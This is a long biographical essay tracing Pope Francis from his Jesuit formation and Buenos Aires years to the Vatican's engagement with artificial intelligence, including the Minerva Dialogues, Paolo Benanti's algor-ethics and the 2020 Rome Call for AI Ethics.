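# Pope Francis, from Jesuit in Buenos Aires to a papacy that took up artificial intelligence

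## Jesuit and Archbishop of Buenos Aires, 1936 to 2013

Pope Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio in Buenos Aires in 1936, led the Catholic Church from 13 March 2013 until his death on 21 April 2025. His father, an Italian immigrant, kept accounts for the railways. Francis was the first Jesuit and the first Latin American to become pope. During his papacy the Vatican took up artificial intelligence as a moral and diplomatic subject. It is harder to tell how much of that work Francis began and how much officials, advisers and technology companies brought to him. His views on technology and the way he made decisions before he moved to Rome at 76 help answer that question.

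### Offices and documents

The Jesuits, formally the Society of Jesus, are a Catholic religious order that Ignatius of Loyola founded in the sixteenth century. A provincial heads all the Jesuits in a territory for a fixed term. Outside the religious orders, the Church's basic unit is the diocese, a district led by a bishop. An archbishop leads an especially important diocese, often with the help of auxiliary bishops. Cardinals are senior churchmen chosen by the pope, and those under eighty elect the next pope in a closed meeting called the conclave.

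The Holy See, headed by the pope, is the central government of the Catholic Church and also conducts diplomacy. The pope governs through the Roman Curia, a group of offices in Rome whose departments, comparable to ministries, are called dicasteries. A pontifical academy is a body of appointed scholars who study questions for the Holy See. It has no governing power, and its statements do not bind anyone.

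Papal and Vatican texts also differ in rank. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and outranks everything else mentioned here. A dicastery publishes a doctrinal note, with the pope's approval, to clarify a point of teaching. The messages that popes issue every year for occasions such as the World Day of Peace rank below these, and ordinary speeches to visiting groups rank lower still. Staff and advisers draft much of this material, so a pope's signature proves that he approved a text but not that the idea was his.

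### From the laboratory to the Jesuits

Bergoglio's only scientific training was a chemical technician's diploma from a technical secondary school and several years of work in the food section of a Buenos Aires laboratory, under the chemist Esther Ballestrino. At 21 he nearly died of pneumonia, and surgeons removed part of a lung. He had already tried the diocesan seminary, but on 11 March 1958 he joined the Jesuits. In *Interview with Pope Francis* (2013), he told the Jesuit editor Antonio Spadaro that the order's missionary spirit, community life and discipline had attracted him. He found the attraction to discipline odd, because he was "a really, really undisciplined person".

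Jesuit formation is slow. A novice spends two years learning the order's life and makes the Spiritual Exercises, a month of guided meditation that Ignatius devised, before he takes vows of poverty, chastity and obedience. He then studies humanities and philosophy, teaches for a time, studies theology, and is ordained a priest. After ordination he makes the Exercises again during the tertianship, a further period of spiritual training. He takes final vows only after completing it, and for many Jesuits these include a special vow to go wherever the pope sends them.

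Bergoglio's Jesuit training took fifteen years. He studied humanities in Chile and philosophy at San Miguel, outside Buenos Aires, and taught literature and psychology in two Jesuit schools. Archbishop Ramón José Castellano ordained him on 13 December 1969, four days before his thirty-third birthday. After a tertianship in Spain, he took his final vows in April 1973.

This training is meant to teach discernment, a way of making choices when none of the options is plainly wrong. The Jesuit prays over each option and notices, over days or weeks, whether it leaves him with a settled peace or with dryness and agitation. He weighs that against the facts and talks it through with a superior or spiritual director. Ignatius said that in a person who is growing better, a good impulse enters quietly, like water into a sponge, while a bad one splashes like water on stone.

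Francis told Spadaro that discernment guided his way of governing. He said he distrusted the first thing that came to mind when he had to make a decision, because it was "usually the wrong thing". He added that large principles have to take shape in particular places and times and among particular people. A leader who relies on this method may take a long time to reach a position on something new.

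### Provincial under the dictatorship

The order made him provincial for Argentina on 31 July 1973, when he was 36. He later called the appointment "crazy". The order had few alternatives because so many Jesuits of the generation above him had gone.

In March 1976 the armed forces took power, and over the next seven years they abducted and killed thousands of people. In May 1976 the navy kidnapped Orlando Yorio and Franz Jalics, two Jesuits under Bergoglio's authority who were living and working in a Buenos Aires shantytown. Their captors tortured them and months later left them outside the city, drugged and partly undressed.

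Yorio argued that Bergoglio, the provincial, had in effect handed the two priests to the death squads by declining to tell the authorities that he supported the priests' work. By many accounts, Bergoglio had also dismissed both men from the order days before their arrest. In a 1999 interview, Yorio said that Bergoglio had done nothing to free them and had in fact done the opposite. The human rights lawyer Myriam Bregman filed a criminal complaint in 2005 accusing Bergoglio of involvement in the kidnapping, but it was unsuccessful.

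Bergoglio said he had worked for their release out of public view. He told this to his authorised biographer, Sergio Rubin, and repeated it in November 2010 as a witness in the trial of crimes committed at the navy's main detention centre. He testified that he had asked both General Jorge Videla, the head of the junta, and Admiral Emilio Massera, the head of the navy, in person to free the two men. He also told Rubin that he had hidden people on church property and had once given his identity papers to a man who resembled him so that the man could leave the country. Alicia Oliveira, a former judge who knew him at the time, confirmed that he helped people flee. She also recalled that when she urged him to speak out publicly, he said he couldn't.

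Yorio died in 2000. Jalics issued two statements within days of Bergoglio's election as pope in March 2013. In the first, he blamed the kidnapping on a former lay colleague who had joined the guerrillas and named the priests under interrogation. Some readers took his silence about Bergoglio as an accusation, so the following week he was more direct: "Orlando Yorio and I were not denounced by Father Bergoglio."

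That is about the best evidence there is likely to be on the charge of denunciation, since it comes from one of the two victims. It does not settle the lesser charge, that Bergoglio, as their superior, left the two men exposed by withdrawing the order's protection. Argentine journalists have continued to cite documents and witnesses that contradict his account. Adolfo Pérez Esquivel, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1980 for his human rights work in Argentina, thought that Bergoglio had perhaps lacked the courage of some other priests but had never collaborated with the regime.

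### Córdoba

When his term as provincial ended in 1979, Bergoglio returned to San Miguel, where he was rector of the Jesuit college from 1980 to 1986 and also a parish priest. By then he was at odds with much of his order. Jesuits around the world increasingly emphasized social justice, while he stressed popular devotion and direct pastoral work. He also opposed liberation theology, the Latin American movement that read the gospel as a call to free the poor from unjust structures. In 1986 the order's superior general, Peter Hans Kolvenbach, replaced him with a man whose views were closer to the order's.

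The trouble was only partly about doctrine. Francis told Spadaro that as a young superior he had not consulted enough and had made decisions "abruptly and by myself". People grew tired of this, and some called him an ultraconservative. He rejected that label ("I have never been a right-winger") and said his manner had caused the trouble. After he had spent some months in Germany and some time at a school in Buenos Aires, his superiors sent him to the Jesuit church in Córdoba, in inland Argentina. By then a former provincial, he served there as a confessor and spiritual director from 1990 to 1992, and he remembered it as a time of great interior crisis.

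In the same answer, Francis said, "when I entrust something to someone, I totally trust that person." He offered it as a point in his favour. It is also useful context for his later dependence on specialists for AI, a subject far from his own training.

### The unfinished thesis on Guardini

In March 1986, Bergoglio began a months-long stay in Germany at Sankt Georgen, a Jesuit faculty in Frankfurt. He went there to work on a doctorate about Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born priest and philosopher who spent his career in Germany.

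Whether he finished it depends on which biography one opens. According to CBCEW's *Pope Francis's Biography*, from the bishops' conference of England and Wales, he went to Córdoba after completing the dissertation. The Lay Centre, a Catholic institute in Rome, also has him completing it. The wording in the Holy See's *Biography of the Holy Father Francis* is that he travelled to Germany "to finish his doctoral thesis", and it seems likely that others turned this intention into a result. (The same biography puts his ordination as a bishop a month too early, so it is not a safe guide on details.)

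Bergoglio did not finish his doctoral thesis. The best evidence comes from Francis himself, who answered written questions from the Italian philosopher Massimo Borghesi in four audio recordings between January and March 2017. In *El modelo de la polaridad*, Borghesi (2020) quotes the working title, which translates as "Polar opposition as a structure of everyday thought and of Christian proclamation" and which Francis said was not quite fixed. Borghesi adds that Bergoglio went back to the manuscript in Córdoba and in 2011 considered completing it once he retired. The day after the papal election, Sankt Georgen also said, in a statement quoted by the Vatican journalist Magister (2013), that Bergoglio had spent a few months there consulting professors about a doctoral project he did not complete.

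Why he broke off is less certain. Borghesi mentions only personal circumstances. Bonner Querschnitte, a German Protestant news service, reports that the order called him home, "probably" as a disciplinary measure. IHU (2013), a Brazilian Jesuit institute, carried an article suggesting that he had never much wanted to go. He later recalled watching planes take off in Germany and wishing he were on board. A disciplinary recall would fit with what came next in Córdoba, but this is an inference.

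The book he was studying was Guardini's *Der Gegensatz* (1925). The title means opposition or contrast, and the book's argument depends on distinguishing this from contradiction (*Widerspruch*). Guardini held that every living thing consists of opposites that need one another, such as form and fullness. A life with only form would be rigid, and one with only fullness would be chaotic, so a living thing has to keep both in tension for as long as it lives. Hegel's dialectic, at least as Guardini's Catholic readers understood it, ends by absorbing the opposites into a higher synthesis, whereas for Guardini the tension remains. Good and evil, however, contradict each other, because evil is the negation of good and not its counterweight, so a person has to choose between them.

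Guardini worked out eight such pairs. Bergoglio used only three: fullness and limit, idea and reality, and the global and the local. From these he drew four rules of thumb that he used for the rest of his life: time is greater than space, unity is greater than conflict, reality is greater than the idea, and the whole is greater than the part. Borghesi points out that Bergoglio himself added the pair of idea and reality, which has no equivalent in Guardini's scheme.

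The Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* later published some of his working notes from 1987 and 1988 as *Interpretare la realtà* (Bergoglio, 2021). In them he argues that the principles for interpreting a reality must come from that reality, and that people who force an ideology onto events will sooner or later find that it cannot account for them. He was criticizing Christians' use of Marxist analysis. The notes do not mention technology, but the same suspicion might extend to other schemes for managing the world from above.

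In 2013 Magister doubted that Guardini had been any sort of master to Francis, who had not named him among his favourite authors in the Spadaro interview. The later recordings count against that, but they also show that Francis had the basic idea before his stay in Frankfurt. In the early 1960s Bergoglio had read Gaston Fessard, a French Jesuit who found the same play of opposites in the Spiritual Exercises. Bergoglio did not name Guardini in his writings of the 1970s and early 1980s. On Borghesi's reading, Guardini confirmed what Bergoglio already thought and gave him better categories for it. Francis returned to the distinction in his 2020 book *Let Us Dream*, where, as Catholic Outlook's *Book Review* notes, he blames "mediocre thinking" for treating fruitful opposites as contradictions.

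Guardini criticized technology in other books, chiefly *Das Ende der Neuzeit* (The End of the Modern World, 1950) and *Die Macht* (Power, 1951). He wrote them after a dictatorship had abolished his professorship and a war had ended with the atomic bomb. He argued that modern people had gained immense power over nature without a matching growth in conscience or self-command. In his view, they had come to see the world as raw material, and their power was growing as if by itself, with nobody clearly answerable for its use. He wanted people to keep using machines but learn to govern their own power, which he thought nothing in modern education prepared them to do.

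This is the root of what Francis would call the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating nature and people as material to be controlled by technical means. According to Borghesi, the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015) cites no author more often than Guardini.

Bergoglio's subject in Frankfurt, though, was the structure of thought, not criticism of technology. Borghesi concedes that the recordings leave it unclear whether the thesis would have discussed technical power at all.

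### Buenos Aires, 1992 to 2013

Cardinal Antonio Quarracino, the Archbishop of Buenos Aires, brought Bergoglio back from Córdoba. At Quarracino's wish, John Paul II named him an auxiliary bishop in May 1992. Bergoglio became archbishop when Quarracino died in February 1998, and John Paul II made him a cardinal on 21 February 2001. His relations with the Jesuits stayed cold. In 1992 the order's authorities asked him not to live in its houses, and he kept away from them until his election as pope.

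The archdiocese had more than three million inhabitants. Bergoglio lived in a small apartment, cooked for himself and travelled by bus and underground. He doubled the number of priests who worked in the shantytowns, and visited them so often that people called him the "slum bishop". The archdiocese owned shares in banks and was close to bankruptcy from overspending. He sold the shares, moved its accounts to ordinary international banks and imposed stricter budgets.

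His way of governing had changed since the 1970s. He met his six auxiliary bishops every two weeks and a council of priests several times a year, and he told Spadaro that their questions had helped him make better decisions. He had less experience with the Curia. He belonged to five of its bodies, as cardinals commonly do, but kept his visits to Rome as short as he could.

From 2005 to 2011 he was president of the Argentine bishops' conference, which apologised under his leadership for the Church's failure to protect people from the junta. He did his largest work outside Argentina in May 2007, when the bishops of Latin America and the Caribbean met at Aparecida, a shrine in Brazil. Bergoglio led the committee that drafted their final document, combining the proposals of many bishops into one text they could all vote for. The document called on the Church to go out as a missionary to the poor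 and to people at the margins, and treated the devotions of ordinary believers as a strength. According to the Holy See's biography, he expected so much of it that he compared it to *Evangelii Nuntiandi*, Paul VI's 1975 letter on preaching the gospel.

The Aparecida document names science and technology among the forces changing the continent, with genetic manipulation and worldwide communication networks as examples. But it is the collective statement of a bishops' meeting. I found no significant statement by Bergoglio himself on computing in the Holy See's biography or in the writings that Borghesi discusses, and neither source suggests that the subject occupied him.

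In December 2011 he turned 75 and submitted his resignation, as canon law requires of bishops at that age. He was still in office, waiting for Benedict XVI to name a replacement, when Benedict resigned in February 2013.

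## Election as pope and the first steps on technology, 2013 to 2018

Benedict XVI left office on 28 February 2013, the first pope to resign in almost six centuries. When the cardinals met before the conclave to discuss the state of the Church, Bergoglio told them in a short speech that a Church absorbed in itself grows sick. He wanted it to go out to the "peripheries", meaning poor and remote places and people far from faith. Cardinal Jaime Ortega of Havana liked the speech enough to ask for his notes.

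On 13 March, the second day of voting, the 115 electors chose Bergoglio on the fifth ballot. He later told journalists that the Brazilian cardinal Cláudio Hummes had embraced him and told him not to forget the poor. That made him think of Francis of Assisi, the medieval saint associated with poverty, peace and love of creation, and he became the first pope to take the name.

### The papacy outside technology

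Francis made his first trip outside Rome in July 2013, to Lampedusa, the Italian island where many migrants from Africa come ashore. The poor and migrants remained central to his preaching, and he made action on climate change one of his main causes. In 2022 he gave the Curia a new constitution that lets lay people, including women, run its departments. From 2021 to 2024 he led the Church through a worldwide consultation, the Synod on Synodality, and women voted in a synod of bishops for the first time. His diplomats helped Cuba and the United States restore relations, and in 2018 they reached an agreement with China on the appointment of bishops.

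Conservative Catholics objected strongly to *Amoris Laetitia* (2016), in which Francis opened a way to communion for some divorced and remarried people. Four cardinals sent him formal questions about it, which he never answered directly. His defenders said he had not changed doctrine and had asked priests to use discernment in hard cases. Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, called the Holy See's agreement with China a betrayal of Catholics who had stayed loyal to Rome. The Holy See replied that all of China's bishops would now be in communion with the pope.

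The most serious criticism of Francis concerned sexual abuse by clergy. In Chile in January 2018, he said that accusations that Bishop Juan Barros had covered up for an abusive priest were slander. He then sent an investigator, and in April he admitted "serious errors" of judgement and apologised to the victims. In 2019 he expelled the former cardinal Theodore McCarrick from the priesthood and required all clergy to report abuse, and cover-ups by bishops, to Church authorities. Survivors' groups objected that the new law did not require anyone to go to the police and left bishops to investigate their peers. Supporters replied that no earlier pope had imposed such a duty on the whole Church.

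The Chilean case fits what Francis had told Spadaro about trusting people completely once he had given them a job. It also shows that testimony from outside his circle could change his mind.

### *Laudato si'* and the technocratic paradigm

In *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis (2015) devoted the third chapter to technology because he thought ecological damage was a symptom and wanted to name the cause. He begins by giving thanks for technology, which he writes has cured and prevented countless evils. He praises medicine, engineering and communications, and even the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper.

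Francis argues that nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology give those with the knowledge, and above all the money, to use them dominance over everyone else, and that nothing guarantees they will use this power well. He draws on Guardini's argument that power has grown faster than conscience, and quotes his statement that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well".

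He then turns to the underlying habit of mind, which he calls the technocratic paradigm. A person who thinks this way treats the world as something formless, there for him to possess and reshape. Francis concedes that people have always intervened in nature, but says that for a long time they worked with what it offered, and now they try to extract everything they can from it. This leads to the belief in unlimited growth, which depends on the false idea that the earth's goods will never run out. The same habit spreads to economics and politics, where people accept each new technique for its potential profit and expect the market to deal with hunger and poverty.

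Francis argues that technology is not neutral, for two reasons. First, its products "create a framework which ends up conditioning lifestyles", usually along lines that suit powerful groups, so a decision that looks purely technical is also a decision about the kind of society people will live in. Second, people's intentions shape a technology from beginning to end. The second reason leaves much more room for hope, because people could have shaped the technology differently.

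Francis takes his language about power and about nature as raw material from Guardini. On work, he draws on the social teaching of earlier popes, including John Paul II. He argues that work is part of the meaning of a life as well as a source of income, so an economy that cuts costs by replacing workers with machines harms people even if someone supports them afterwards. He also uses one of his four rules from his years studying Guardini, that realities are more important than ideas, to criticize specialists who lose sight of the whole.

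His remedy is to slow down and direct technology toward people's actual problems. "Nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age," he writes. His discussion of genetically modified crops is an example. He does not judge them as a class, and he grants that there is no conclusive proof that they harm human health. He worries more that a few owners end up with the land and that farmers come to depend on large seed producers. He asks for independent research and a debate that includes everyone affected.

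Much of the groundwork for Francis's later view of AI is already in *Laudato Si'*, which discusses the concentration of power, the values built into a design, and displaced workers. Bishop Paul Tighe, the Vatican official who dealt most with Silicon Valley, told Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, that the encyclical offered "an immediate framework for thinking about AI" (interview in Green 2022, *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*). Francis made the connection himself in the encyclical's sequel, *Laudate Deum* (2023), where he treated AI as a new advance of the same technocratic paradigm.

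But in chapter three of the encyclical he mentions robotics and the digital revolution only in a list of achievements. He does not discuss AI, whether as machines that decide about parole or choose targets, or as software that imitates a person. He also called it "inconceivable" nowadays to employ technology as a mere instrument, which is hard to reconcile with his later view, quoted in The Atlantic, that AI is "above all else a tool". The encyclical gave him a way to judge AI once others brought it to his attention, but it does not show that he was already thinking about it in 2015.

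### The pope and his devices

Francis once called himself a "disaster" with technology, but he took over Benedict's Twitter account in 2013 and joined Instagram in 2016. *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (Dobush, 2019) reports that by February 2019 he had nearly 18 million followers on Twitter and 6 million on Instagram. Visitors took so many selfies with him that people in the Vatican called him the "Snapchat Pope". In a 2014 message, he called the internet "a gift from God" because it could bring people closer to one another.

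Technology ethics was not at first a central concern for Francis, according to a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business and based on interviews with nearly thirty executives, clergymen and others. The Journal reported that he worried at times that the world's poor were being left behind in access to social media. *Laudato si'* does discuss technology, but as a form of power over nature and people. He took up the narrower subject of software companies' conduct later.

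### Visitors from Silicon Valley in 2016

In 2016 Francis met Apple's Tim Cook, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Discussions at the Vatican that year focused on how technology could do good. Francis mentioned to Schmidt that he could use help with a YouTube channel for young people, and Schmidt sent a team from Google to the Vatican for several weeks. The channel never appeared, and the Journal's sources said that the slow Vatican bureaucracy had frustrated the team.

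The more substantial event of 2016, to which Francis contributed little, was a workshop on the power and limits of AI that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences held on 30 November and 1 December. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed the Academy's *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016). The only churchman among its twenty signatories was the Academy's chancellor, Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo.

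The signatories saw no evidence that a "run-away intelligence with a will of its own" was imminent. They worried about more immediate problems: lost jobs, wider income gaps, companies keeping the revenue from AI, an arms race, and unknown effects on children's brains. They recommended that outside civil boards evaluate AI regularly and openly, including military systems, and suggested that developers might have to pass safety and ethical tests before release, much as carmakers crash-test cars. They also asked for special attention to the goals engineers set for AI systems to optimise, since these "may have unexpected biases or inhuman consequences".

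Tighe told Green that the Academy had taken up AI "very autonomously", and that its scientific members had encouraged Sánchez Sorondo to do so. It had already held a workshop on big data in 2015. The visit began a long connection for Hassabis. In an interview at the time for Catholic News Agency's *Vatican weighs in on power, limits of artificial intelligence*, he welcomed the Church's interest. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* lists a Pius XI Medal from Francis and the Academy in 2020. The Holy See Press Office's *Appointment of ordinary members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2024) records that Francis appointed him and five others to the Academy on 8 March 2024. The pope makes these appointments, but the academicians choose the candidates, so this is better evidence of Hassabis's standing among scientists than of any plan of Francis's.

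### The Minerva Dialogues

The Minerva Dialogues, closed annual meetings in Rome between technology leaders and Church officials and scholars, also began in 2016. They are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a church of the Dominican friars, and the first group met in the friars' library next door. In 1633, in the same complex, the Inquisition had forced Galileo to renounce his view that the earth moves around the sun. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, told The Atlantic that it felt "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

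Éric Salobir, a French Dominican and former banker, brought the two sides together. Since 2012 he had run Optic, a Dominican network that held private consultations on new technologies (Heilweil, *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, 2019). In 2018 he helped organise a hackathon at the Vatican, where students wrote software for migrants, social inclusion and dialogue between religions. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce supported it, and Francis gave it his blessing.

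Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, Hoffman and other executives approached Salobir at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and asked how they could contact the Vatican. The Atlantic reports instead that the Vatican sent the invitations and Salobir approached Hoffman. Tighe, who was at the first meeting, had told Green in December 2021 that the technology side "were the ones who did the inviting initially". His recollection is the earlier one and probably the more reliable, but Salobir had been courting technologists for years, so both versions may be partly true.

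Francis has no part in either version of how the meetings started. Anne Bouverot, who took part in 2025, writes in *The Vatican's voice of reason on AI* (2025) that he had been keen to establish such a dialogue. But she was writing after his death about his efforts as a whole, and does not describe how the meetings started.

Schmidt and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have attended. The early meetings drew staff from the Vatican's communications and justice offices and people from Rome's pontifical universities. Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024) notes that the group has no website and follows the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

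The participants discuss texts they have all read. At first these were articles that the Silicon Valley side chose because readers with no technical background could follow them. The Vatican academics responded with ideas from Thomas Aquinas and the medieval schools, which then needed explaining to the visitors. Tighe thought that much of the best conversation happened away from the table. Hoffman remembered arguing that AI, once its technical flaws were fixed, might be better than a human judge at criminal sentencing. A Catholic participant interrupted him to ask, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?"

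People familiar with the meetings told the Journal that the discussions were mainly about the promise of digitisation at first, then about the political polarisation that came with it, and increasingly about coming breakthroughs in AI. Tighe recalled in The Irish Times that the executives came to the very first meeting "to alert us to something that was coming", and that the speed of AI's development surprised even them. Perhaps AI was discussed from the start but was not yet the main subject. Tighe was looking back ten years later, when AI's importance was already clear.

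Both sides had something to gain. Salobir told Heilweil that technology leaders needed somewhere to speak off the record about their doubts. The Journal also reported that companies hoped to win over a moral authority and potentially steer its influence on governments. The Atlantic points out that the meetings offered the Church a way to regain influence in a secular world. An obvious weakness of the arrangement was that Church officials new to AI were learning about it from people who were building and selling it, and from articles those people had chosen.

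Tighe became the Vatican's main contact, mostly, he says, because English was his first language. He had trained in law and moral theology, moved to Rome in 2007 to work on communications and helped set up the papal Twitter account. Francis moved him to the Pontifical Council for Culture in 2015. He also heard about AI at technology conferences. Dulle (2025) writes in the Jesuit magazine *America* that he attended the 2016 Web Summit in Lisbon, where AI was the hot topic. Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026) reports that he also went to Minerva talks in California for several years.

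When Green asked how the Vatican and Francis had become interested in AI, Tighe answered that these were "two separate questions". Vatican officials had learned of it through the Minerva Dialogues and from international bodies, while Francis had heard about it from a group of European business leaders. In about 2018 Francis called in Tighe, who had been discussing AI for two years. He told Tighe that the business leaders thought the Church should reflect on AI more deliberately, and asked him to develop the contacts. This was Francis's first known instruction on AI.

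### First statements on AI

Francis was not the first pope to use the term "artificial intelligence". Dulle quotes Benedict XVI complaining in 2007 of "an artificial intelligence ever more enslaved to experimental techniques", although Benedict seems to have meant a way of thinking more than a kind of machine.

In January 2016 Francis sent a message to the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The theme was the "fourth industrial revolution", and Christian Today's *Pope Francis tells Davos elite* reports that he responded to it with a warning about robots. Francis's earliest known mention of AI by name is in his *Address to Participants in the Plenary Session* (2016), which he gave to the Academy of Sciences on 28 November, two days before its workshop. He listed "a passionate seminar on power and the limits of artificial intelligence" among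 the topics on the programme. The rest of the speech was about ecology, including the harm that new "techno-economic" power could do to democracy and freedom.

A year later, on 18 November 2017, the Council for Culture made the future of humanity the theme of its own assembly. Francis's *Address to Participants in the Plenary Session of the Pontifical Council for Culture* (2017) responded to the subjects its members had chosen, starting with medicine and genetics. AsiaNews' *Pope* (2017) reports that he also spoke of "autonomous and thinking machines" and said that not everything technically possible is ethically acceptable.

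He made his first general demand about AI in January 2018 in *Message of the Holy Father to Professor Klaus Schwab* (2018), again written for Davos. He wrote that people must use AI, robotics and other innovations to serve humanity and protect the earth, but that some assessments unfortunately foresaw the opposite. Orbiter's *The (Holy) Ghost in the Machine* called AI an unusual topic for a pontiff and said the message was mostly about the poor. Francis did not go to Davos, and Cardinal Peter Turkson, who headed the dicastery for human development, read the text aloud.

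## The Vatican bodies and advisers that worked on AI from 2019

From 2019 the Pontifical Academy for Life did the most visible work on AI in the Vatican. John Paul II had founded it in February 1994, at the prompting of the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune, because biomedicine was changing quickly. For two decades its members worked mainly on abortion, euthanasia and embryo research.

### How a bioethics academy came to AI

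Francis made Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia president of the Pontifical Academy for Life in August 2016. Paglia came from Sant'Egidio, a lay Catholic movement known for peace mediation and work with the poor. New statutes that October ended every member's term at the end of the year. In June 2017 Francis named 45 members to five-year terms, including some former members and some non-Catholics. He no longer required members to sign a declaration in defence of life, as earlier members had. Some of the people he had dropped saw the changes as a retreat on abortion and founded a rival academy.

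In *Humana Communitas*, a letter for the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary, Francis (2019) asked its members to study "emergent" and "convergent" technologies, including information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. He was thinking largely of the human body, which new techniques could alter and expose to market forces. He did not mention AI by name.

Paglia later cited this letter as the Academy's mandate. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), he also gave journalists a second reason, saying that "those directly concerned" had invited the Academy to take up the subject. He added that it had not abandoned its traditional work on the beginning and end of life.

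In February 2019 the members met to discuss "roboethics", the ethics of building and using robots. Francis (2019), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, said much more than he had in his short message to Davos the year before. He said the term "artificial intelligence" could mislead, because machines carry out useful tasks without knowing or acting as people do. He argued that people who credit machines with human capacities too hastily may let the logic of devices determine what a life is worth. He also applied one of his four rules, that the whole is greater than the part, to argue against the idea that the sum of the brain's functions explains consciousness.

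### Paolo Benanti and algor-ethics

The Academy's main specialist on AI was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar born in Rome in the early 1970s. Horowitz (2024), in *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, reports that as a boy Benanti tried to re-engineer a home computer to play video games, and that he later studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University. He felt that something was missing and joined the Franciscans in 1999. He wrote his dissertation on human enhancement and cyborgs and went on to teach moral theology and ethics at the Gregorian, a pontifical university in Rome. He had known Paglia since he was 12, when his scout troop did charity work in Paglia's parish.

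Benanti calls his approach algor-ethics, which means building ethical principles into the design of algorithms. At the 2020 press conference, he said that a machine makes choices based on values, but that these are only numbers in its data. People who want it to respect moral values must therefore find a way to express them in numbers too, or, as he put it, "make good and bad evaluations computable".

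One of his examples was lending, where an algorithm may predict who will repay a loan much better than a bank manager can, yet be unable to give a reason for turning someone down. A system trained only to avoid defaults may learn to reject nearly everyone from a poor district, including people who would have repaid. An engineer following Benanti's approach might limit how much error rates can differ between districts, make the system give a reason for each refusal, and send doubtful cases to a member of staff.

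When groups repay loans at different rates, a lending system often can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness. Someone has to choose among the measures before an engineer can write a fairness rule. Algor-ethics makes that choice harder to overlook, but it doesn't determine which measure to use.

Francis used the word in speeches in November 2019 and February 2020, which is firm evidence that an adviser's idea reached his texts. But he gave it a slightly different meaning. Benanti talked about what goes into the code, while Francis described a shared review, by people from many disciplines, of how technology enters human relationships.

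### Microsoft's president meets the pope

Benanti's contact with Microsoft began in 2017, when he spoke on the ethics of AI at an event organised by Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, then head of the Council for Culture, at the Italian embassy to the Holy See. Microsoft officials in the audience asked to stay in touch. In 2018 he told Paglia, "Look, something big is moving." Soon afterwards, according to Horowitz, the Microsoft contacts asked him to help arrange a meeting between Francis and the company's president, Brad Smith. This is probably why some accounts date his link with Microsoft to 2017 and others to 2018.

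Paglia was interested but wary. He recalled in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business that his staff had told him, "This guy wants the Vatican's stamp of approval," and suggested that the meeting might be about sales. He agreed to see Smith anyway, and said they got on so well that it was "almost love at first sight".

Francis received Smith on 13 February 2019, with no time for a full briefing. Beforehand, he asked Paglia, "Tell me, who is this guy?" Paglia thought he needed to make an emotional impact, so he said that Smith was a lawyer who helped immigrants, rather than the president of Microsoft. "OK, let's go then," Francis replied. Paglia's description was true, since Smith had co-founded a charity that gives migrant children legal help.

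Benanti was there to translate the technical terms. He told Horowitz that Francis did not at first realise what Microsoft did, but liked it when Smith pulled from his pocket a highlighted copy of one of the pope's speeches about social media. Francis became more animated when they turned from the technology to what he could do to protect vulnerable people. Dobush reported that they also discussed the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and that the Academy and Microsoft announced a joint prize of €6,000 for a doctoral dissertation on AI in the service of human life. Smith told the Vatican's newspaper that AI needed new laws as well as strong ethics.

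Paglia and Benanti give much the same account, and neither had an obvious reason to play down the pope's part. Microsoft asked for the meeting, Benanti passed on the request, and Paglia then presented the visitor in terms he knew Francis would care about. Francis already had a general view of AI, as his Davos message shows, but the partnership with Microsoft was not his idea.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

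Paglia and Smith went on to prepare the Rome Call, a voluntary pledge of about twelve pages. The first parties signed it on 28 February 2020, at the end of an Academy assembly on AI whose workshop had drawn 356 participants from 41 countries. Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) gives its six principles, which in brief are:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must in principle be explainable.
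- **Inclusion:** everyone should be able to benefit, and developers must consider the needs of all people.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- **Impartiality:** developers must not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** systems must work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

Paglia signed for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft and John Kelly III for IBM. The other two signatories were Qu Dongyu, head of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, and the Italian minister Paola Pisano. David Sassoli, president of the European Parliament, attended the ceremony but did not sign. Benanti had sat on the Italian government's commission for a national AI strategy from 2018.

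According to Catholic World Report (2020), the text also recommends, besides its six principles, that people should know when they are dealing with a machine and that schools should overhaul their curricula. The signatories also wanted new regulation for technologies that pose a high risk to human rights, and named facial recognition as an example.

Francis was unwell that day, so Paglia read out his speech. In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) called digital technology "a gift from God" and the Call "an important step". He also described how algorithms extract data from the traces people leave online and use it to control their habits for commercial or political ends. "A select few know everything about us while we know nothing about them," he wrote. The Call's signatories included two companies that hold a great deal of such data. He said it was not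 enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and asked for "intermediate social bodies" to represent users and educators.

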